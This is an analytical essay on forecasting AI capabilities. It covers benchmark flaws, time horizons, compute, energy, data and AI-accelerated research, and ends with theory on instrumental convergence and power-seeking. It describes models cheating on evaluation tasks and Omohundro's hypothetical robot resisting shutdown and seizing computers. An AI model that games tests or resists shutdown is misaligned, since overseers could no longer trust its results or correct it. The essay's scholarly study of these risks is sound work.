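Aaronson had a better example, the ordinary computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, order food, keep a diary and do difficult sums, when these abilities have nothing in common. Each of those jobs still needs its own program, which partly supports Pinker. A language model needs less separate engineering. The same weights translate, write software and answer questions about law. Companies sell one model for all these jobs because that is cheaper than building a gadget for each.

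### How the earlier predictions turned out

In 2022 Pinker considered whether larger models would stop making GPT-3's silly mistakes and wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He thought enormous amounts of text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off the program. In 2023 he pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted the technology would improve exponentially. Later models stopped making these mistakes, and many people now use chatbots for their email.

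Alexander traces this record back to 2019 and says that at each stage Pinker seems to have thought further progress implausible. That is slightly unfair to Pinker, who only expressed doubt in 2022. He also said then that even a model without the mistakes would be no closer to AGI, "whatever that is", so the success of such a model doesn't refute his main claim. But the improvements came in so many subjects at once that they count against the picture of separate gadgets.

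In 2022 Pinker wrote that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he goes further in his open letter, conceding that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

Alexander admits no error in his own forecasts and says that the view he defended in 2022 did "a pretty good job". Aaronson was more self-critical. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his comment that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought the idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough was one of the stupidest he had ever heard, because he expected the necessary research to take centuries or even millennia.

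### Does "smarter" need a definition?

Alexander answers Pinker that words like "bigger" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. He uses a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues to show this. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because size isn't a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only inches high, so the parody concludes that it would be naive to call a machine "bigger" than a human. But anyone can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a human without defining size.

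If one model does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it is more capable however one weights the tasks. GPT-6 compares with GPT-2 in roughly this way. Current models and people each do better at some tasks, so Pinker is right that which is more capable depends on which tasks one counts. But strong AI would be an extreme case, and its definition refers to a list of tasks and doesn't require a common quantity underlying them.

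The parody doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. A shipyard that can lengthen a hull can also widen it, but each mental ability might need its own invention. Alexander accepts that AI is now "spiky", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. He expects this unevenness to end, because if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually exceed human level.

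AI's average score across mental abilities could pass the human average long before strong AI arrives. Suppose nearly all mental work depends on ten abilities, and AI reaches human level in nine of them by 2028 and in the tenth in 2045. An index that averaged the ten could pass the human average before 2030, but there would be no strong AI until 2045. If the tenth ability stopped improving before it reached human level, strong AI would never arrive.

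### The general factor in people, animals and models

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*, or general intelligence, and IQ tests are designed to measure it. Pinker has defended *g* in his books, so Alexander could reply that if human abilities are correlated, a machine's might be too.

In Aaronson's sequel, Pinker answers that *g* describes differences between people and doesn't explain how thinking works. Better swimmers in the pentathlon are probably also better fencers and shooters on average, but this doesn't explain how muscles work or how to build a super-athlete. He adds that *g* means little outside the human range. By the 1970s, a few lines of code could recall strings of digits, one part of an IQ test, far better than any person. Other programs could beat people at several other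 parts, but none of them could drive a car.

The old programs show how human tests can mislead when applied to machines. We can infer something about a person who remembers twenty digits because that skill tends to go with other abilities, but a programmer can give a program the memory without the rest. This is less of a problem with language models, which have a far wider range of abilities.

Alexander says researchers have found a similar general factor in rats, primates and birds, and across animal species as a whole. This would extend *g* well beyond the human range. But evolution produced all these animals, and their brains share many parts, so the finding is only indirect evidence about neural networks.

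His evidence about models is more direct. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict what future models would be able to do from the published scores of existing ones. Their method had three steps:

1. They made a table of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives its size as 77 models and seven benchmarks.
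2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the seven scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for most of the variation left over, and so on.
3. They took the first three components as a model's capabilities, and assumed that its score on a further task rises along an S-shaped curve as a weighted sum of the three increases.

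Alexander says that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in a model's scores "on any benchmark". But that percentage is calculated across the whole table of scores, and the factor may fit one benchmark much better than another. Ruan and colleagues also kept three components for their predictions, while Alexander mentions only one.

Even a share of 80 per cent wouldn't show that there is a single ability. Suppose that seven benchmarks, all converted to the same scale, correlate equally with one another, with correlation $r$. The first component's share of the variance is then

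$$\frac{1+6r}{7},$$

which comes to 80 per cent when $r$ is about 0.77. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that entirely separate abilities can produce correlations like this. Imagine a thousand small skills that vary independently, and let each test draw on a random 77 per cent of them. Any two tests then share many skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.77. The first component would explain 80 per cent of the variance, although no general ability exists.

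The correlation between AI models' scores on different skills has a simpler explanation than general intelligence. Children with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Similarly, companies that train larger models usually also give them more computer code, more chemistry and more of everything else, so scores on two skills would rise together even if the skills had no mechanism in common.

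Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing models trained with the same computing power, or by training a model in one skill and seeing whether others improve. Alexander claims that skills such as writing sonnets and forecasting elections often improve without specific training. That would be the right kind of evidence, but the study he cites for it measured correlation.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that Ruan and colleagues used only the weaker models' results to predict performance on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks. Their predictions were more accurate than ones based on computing power or the number of weights. The common pattern therefore extended to some tasks that had not been used to find it, though these were also tasks that people knew how to score.

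A forecaster may not need to know whether one ability is growing or a thousand, as long as they grow together. Pinker himself says that horsepower is a meaningful number even though it doesn't explain how a car moves. The difference matters for abilities that the training leaves out, which should improve anyway if there is one general ability but may not if there are a thousand separate ones. Epoch's capabilities index can't be used to tell which is true, because its formula gives each model a single capability number from the start.

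### Faults in the tests

A test can also fail to measure the one skill it is meant for. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports for open-source software, and a model solves one if its fix passes the software's own tests. The best models were scoring about 80 per cent when OpenAI announced, in February 2026, that it would stop reporting the scores.

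Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions without working them out. This suggests contamination, meaning that the problems or their answers were in the training data.

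Memorised answers make the score too high, while tests that reject correct repairs make it too low. About 82 of the problems are flawed, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score only 84 per cent. So a curve that flattened out near 80 per cent would be poor evidence that models had stopped improving at programming.

Landgrebe and Smith compare these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that draws on private software to prevent contamination. At its release, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. They rightly warn that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the difference is due to contamination.

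Contamination is hard to rule out elsewhere too. In one experiment, researchers hid one wrong answer from each of a set of multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing which of many possible wrong answers was hidden, so the models had probably seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

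Companies can also raise their scores by choosing what to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Landgrebe and Smith cite an investigation that found some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

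Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure gets worse once people start aiming at it. They also say that the failure of a test does not prove that the ability is missing.

Other tests have had similar faults, but these are often much too small to explain the rise in scores. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them. When the hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Even if 42 per cent of that tier had been impossible to answer correctly, the model would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the corrected tier in September 2026.

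ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The same model was run with two different harnesses, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. It scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

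The higher score is the better guide to what the whole product can do, because customers can use OpenAI's features too. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. The choice of harness made a difference of 37 points in September, but even the lower score was 62 points above the best score six months earlier, which was 0.5 per cent in March 2026.

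How evaluators treat cheating can affect a time horizon even more, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. The table converts the success rate under each treatment into a horizon, using the steepness of Claude Opus 4.5's curve.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
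|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 42 hours |

The longest horizon is more than four times the shortest. That is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the recent pace. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, but an employer who asked for working software wouldn't accept code that passes the tests without working. If cheating becomes more common with each new model, the choice of treatment also affects the slope of the curve.

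### How the gains carry over to real work

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and much professional work can't be marked that way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

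Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. But the result fits METR's finding in November that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The agents could carry out a research plan but couldn't produce research that specialists would accept, which suggests that the second ability may be lagging.

OpenAI's records of its own research, which Naam uses to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress, cover many more tasks. The same kind of curve that METR fits can convert these records into a rough time horizon, if two-to-four-hour tasks are assumed to typically take 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks 5.7 hours.

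| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed on their own | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed on their own | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |

The October horizon is about one-eighteenth of the best models' 40-hour horizon on METR's newer tasks in September. In the spring, the ratio was about one-fourteenth. Naam is therefore right that the gap is large, but these figures are too rough to show that it is growing.

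However, agents have been improving at real work almost as fast as on the benchmarks. A rise from 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours in seven months is a doubling every five months, compared with about four months on METR's tasks. At that rate, agents would succeed half the time at a month of real research by about mid-2029, roughly two years later than METR's results suggest. The March figure relies on extending the curve below two hours, so the true rate could be somewhat faster or slower.

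Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers to a project, while a company probably estimates how long its own staff would need. If newcomers take three times as long, the gap shrinks from eighteenfold to sixfold. The records are also weak because they are OpenAI's estimates of its own success, and its staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents more, but overstate it if staff have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

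The criticisms therefore give more reason to doubt the level of the curves than their direction. A model with a 40-hour horizon probably falls far short of being able to replace an employee for a week. But it would be wrong to conclude from the faulty tests that models have barely improved, because the rise also appears in corrected tests, in new kinds of puzzle and in a company's daily work.

The evidence that the rise is general is much weaker. There is good evidence for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The evidence is weak for choosing a worthwhile research question or running a business for ten years, because nobody has a long series of scores for those abilities. A forecaster who expects them to reach human level is inferring this from the fact that many other abilities have risen together, and Pinker's objection still has force against that inference.

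## What drives the curves and whether they will continue

Even a curve that measures the right thing can flatten, and steady growth so far is weak evidence that it won't flatten soon. Suppose that no model built by present methods can ever get past a time horizon of 200 hours, a little over a working month. On an S-curve with ceiling $C$, growth slows as the horizon approaches the ceiling:

$$ \frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt}=k\left(1-\frac{H}{C}\right),$$

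where $H$ is the horizon and $k$ is the rate at which a plain exponential would grow. At 12 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, growth would still be $1-12/200$, or 94 per cent, of the exponential rate. The table starts both curves at 12 hours and assumes a doubling every four months when nothing limits growth.

| Date | Exponential | S-curve with a 200-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
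| September 2026 | 40 hours | 35 hours |
| February 2027 | 96 hours | 68 hours |
| February 2028 | 768 hours | 161 hours |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its measurements can't separate 35 hours from 40. The September result of about 40 hours fits both curves. By the time the difference between the curves became obvious, models would be doing tasks that take people weeks. A forecaster who wants earlier warning has to look at what makes the curve rise and how long that can last.

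Gary Marcus expects the trend to stop. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law, and that "Moore's Law ran out." He is right that no law of nature guarantees the trend. But Moore's law held for about 50 years, and his examples of fading progress look weaker now. One was GPT-5, which he thought was "just okay". Its time horizon was about three hours, and within six months a newer model had reached 12 hours.

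### Computing power and algorithms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast the main inputs to AI have been growing.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times |
| Computing power of all the world's AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times |
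| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3 times (estimates run from 1.5 to 10) |

Algorithms become three times as efficient when they reach the same level of ability with a third of the computing power. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

On Epoch's capabilities index, models have gained about 6.5 points each time the computing power behind them grew by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If a gain in efficiency counts the same as more computing power, the yearly gain should be roughly

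$$6.5\ln 4+6.5\ln 3\approx 9+7=16\text{ points}.$$

The measured rate is about 14 points a year. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in computing power doesn't explain. But if companies could no longer increase the computing power they use for training, the index would, by this rough calculation, rise by about 7 points a year, half the recent pace.

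Progress might be slower if better algorithms depend on more computing power. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones, so some new methods may help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more chips to run them on, and progress would eventually stop if the supply of new chips did. A more hopeful possibility is that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they kept getting more computing power, and that they would find other methods if it ran short.

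The computing power used for training has been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue forever. However, in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company in that position could keep its training growing this much faster than the chip supply for about seven years by moving all of that computing power to training, but it would then have none left for experiments.

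### Electricity

Critics often ask what would power a strong AI. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, by Epoch's ranking, was xAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 8 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, a little under 3 per cent.

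Epoch has estimated that the power needed to train a leading model roughly doubles every year. If the largest site grew at that pace, it would need

$$946\times 2^4\approx 15{,}000\text{ megawatts}$$

by September 2030. This is the output of 15 large reactors, or more than two-fifths of Britain's average electricity demand, in one place. Over a year it would come to about 130 terawatt-hours, or 0.4 per cent of what the world generates now.

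The world could spare that much electricity, but getting it to a single site by 2030 would be very hard. A reactor usually takes more than five years to build, and new transmission lines are often slow too. Companies can avoid some of the delay by burning gas on site or by spreading a training run over several data centres. They also face local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

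A shortage of power would slow progress but not necessarily end it. Epoch estimates that leading AI chips do about 40 per cent more computing per watt each year. If the electricity supply stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the calculation above would give about 9 index points a year instead of 16.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently require much power. The Colossus 2 data centre draws as much as 47 million brains. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, which Colossus 2 uses in 20 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a company trains a model once and can then run many copies of it, but it still shows that present machines are nowhere near the physical limit. It doesn't show how to get closer, and engineers may have to build the first strong AI with inefficient methods,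 if they can build it at all.

### Data

A model learns best when its training text grows along with its size, so four times the computing power calls for about twice the text. In 2024 Epoch estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, and large models were then trained on about 15 trillion. If the amount used for training doubled every year, companies would run out of text in a little over four years, around 2028.

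Reward training depends much less on human writing. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times, and a computer can check every attempt, so practice is almost unlimited. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects this to produce superhuman ability in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where checking is easy and nearly perfect. He doesn't expect the same for judgement. Data could therefore limit some abilities but not others, which would make models' abilities even more uneven than they are now.

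Researchers disagree about how serious the limit is. Some argue that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, including carefully filtered web pages. Cunningham and colleagues note that filtering helps only once, but think companies could keep making better practice tasks, perhaps with AI's help.

### Money

AI companies pay for chips and power with revenue and investors' money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he covers. Most of the increase came from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and now makes up more of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it is the larger part of the industry.

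Steady progress has required rapidly growing budgets. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. An industry that spent $1 trillion a year and tripled its spending annually would be spending more than the world economy produces within five years. Unless AI greatly enlarges the economy first, growth in computing power has to slow by the early 2030s.

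### AI's help with AI research

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement could speed up the next and make up for a slowdown in the other drivers. This is called recursive self-improvement, although some people use the term for any AI help with this research and others only for AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues define a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires that progress would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips.

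The test depends on a loop with three links: better models make research more productive, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better models. The product of the links' strengths has to be greater than 1.

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more research has gone with about 1 per cent more efficiency. The strength of this link is 1.
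2. A gain of 1 per cent in efficiency raises the capabilities index by about 0.065 points, which gives the figure of 6.5 again.
3. Let $r$ be the proportional increase in research effort that one extra index point brings. Nobody has measured $r$ well.

The condition is $1\times 6.5\times r>1$, so $r$ must exceed about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher than the last has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

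To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that they are four times as productive with AI. That gives $(\ln 4)/16$, or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, and using those changes the result a good deal.

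| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.5 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |

Naam says the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The smallest gain in the table falls within his range, so he and people who think the threshold is close may disagree mostly about how much AI helps researchers today. The gain per point also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

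Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself and cause an explosion, AI could more than double the effect of human research. With a gain of 9 per cent per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. An extra 1 per cent of human research then raises efficiency by 1 per cent directly, 0.56 per cent through the better AI that results, 0.31 per cent on the next round, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent.

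METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is consistent with such a loop. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but calls that number very uncertain.

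The estimated speed-up is not robust. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look like more of a change than it is. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster engineer doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

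Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the matter. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable worry, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement. An earlier episode shows why this is uncomfortable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described its speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators from the private version of the same report.

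In the companies' other records, AI helps a lot but does little on its own. Naam reports that even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished only 86 per cent without human help. In Anthropic's chart of its own research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of tasks but completes none autonomously. Yet researchers clearly find the help worth paying for. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August.

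### What could stop the loop

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others, and the slow parts will then limit overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI made one a thousand times more efficient and left the other unchanged, training as a whole would become only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to help with the other process too. Some of the slow parts may not be technical. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

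AI may also use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The Decoder describes a relevant test by METR. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made 82 improvements, for a combined 33-fold speed-up. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the highly tuned program and up to $10,000 each in computing power, but they made only small contributions.

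The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about what persistence can do. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in a few years from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. An important difference is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while the only sure way to find out whether an idea improves a very large model is to train one using it.

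None of these obstacles is certain to limit progress soon. Two of the paper's economists write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's team at Anthropic also saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during its visit.

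### How earlier forecasts have fared

Expert panels have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low, if METR's estimate is right. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

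Forecasters on Metaculus made the opposite mistake on one question, expecting progress too soon. In March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, they predicted "weakly general AI" in about two years. In July 2026 their forecast was August 2028, still about two years away. The question requires one system to pass a particular kind of Turing test and learn an old video game, among other things, so the delay may be partly because nobody has tried to build and test such a system. The forecast for a more demanding version hardly moved over the same period and is now October 2032.

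Progress so far has been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress. Its authors graded it early in 2026 and found that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario begins in April 2025 and has a superhuman AI programmer arriving in March 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would arrive about a year later.

Their lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which they scored as progressing at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, they explained that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The increase since then was close to what they expected. They also said that the leading companies' revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than when they did the grading.

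The scenario also forecast that models would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 11-hour programming tasks by July 2026. METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam estimates a horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch's rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five index points. Astra came out in September, so by that estimate the forecast was two months early. For real research tasks at OpenAI, however, Naam estimates that the 80 per cent horizon was roughly 15 minutes in July, about one forty-fourth of the 11 hours forecast for programming tasks.

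Long-range forecasts have no such record, and they are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that when a large survey asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, the median answer moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The later survey put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date. Some delay is plausible because employers and laws adapt slowly, but so long a gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the two questions through together.

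## Whether a strong AI's conduct can be deduced from theory

Capability curves forecast only what a machine will be able to do. Some philosophers and computer scientists think they can also predict something about what it would choose to do, without knowing how it works or what its makers trained it to want. They start from the fact that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win yacht races would both be glad of more money. Money is an instrumental goal for them, meaning something they pursue because it helps with almost any other goal.

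### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a machine with a harmless goal might still be harmful. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win games while it is off, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. More computers would let it examine more moves, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

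*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

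A modest final goal doesn't necessarily remove these reasons. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. But Bostrom gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and one with reliable advisers might not need more knowledge. An agent with equally powerful rivals might have more to lose than to gain from expanding.

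Bostrom thinks people could know a superintelligence's intermediate aims even if they couldn't predict the actions it would take to achieve them. Similarly, an ordinary chess player can predict that she will lose to the world champion, but not which moves the champion will make. If she could predict the moves, she would be as good as the champion.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Critics can always think of a goal for which survival is useless. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to count how many goals favour survival. They represent a goal by a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number for how good it is. Their agent always takes the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

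In a simplified version of their main example, an agent can switch itself off for good, go into a room on the left or go into a room on the right. The left room has one place where it can settle, A, and the right room has two, B and C. The agent is very patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. Suppose it values the four endings at 3, 2, 1 and 0, in any of the 24 possible orders. It will make whichever first move leads to the ending worth 3.

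| First move | Endings it leaves open | Orders that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Go left | A | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | B or C | 12 of 24 |

Staying on is best under three-quarters of the preference orders, although none of them includes a wish to survive for its own sake. If staying on lets an agent choose among $n$ endings, switching off is best under only one order in $n+1$.

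The general proof uses the same symmetry. Exchanging the values of "off" and A turns any reward function for which switching off is best into one for which A is best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean at least half of the ways of rearranging the values, whatever the values are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters for the original example. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more possible endings, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

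Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of an agent in state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward that an agent with reward function $R$ could collect from $s$ onwards, and $E_R$ is the average over possible reward functions. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is higher for a more patient agent. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each ending's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a very patient agent has a power of 1/2 once it is switched off and 2/3 in the room on the right.

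The best action sometimes brings less power than an alternative. Turner and colleagues describe a case where one route keeps three endings open and another keeps only two. The second route is better for two-thirds of goals, because the first would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues' results on power-seeking assume an agent that acts perfectly in a small world it can see completely, and no real system does that. Turner and Tadepalli relax the assumption of perfect action and find similar tendencies in many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing the goal can redirect them. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power, and they don't know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

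### What a count of goals leaves out

Engineers don't choose a model's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why this matters with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the ways of rearranging his values across the four options would favour a crime, just as three-quarters favour staying on in the example above. But this doesn't make him at all likely to commit one, because he got his values from his upbringing, not at random.

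Defenders can reply that training isn't much like an upbringing. It rewards good conduct in the situations it includes but doesn't determine what a model will do in others. The count describes what to expect from an arbitrary goal, so people find it alarming or irrelevant depending on how much of a model's motivation they think training leaves arbitrary. The theorem can't be used to settle that disagreement because it doesn't cover training.

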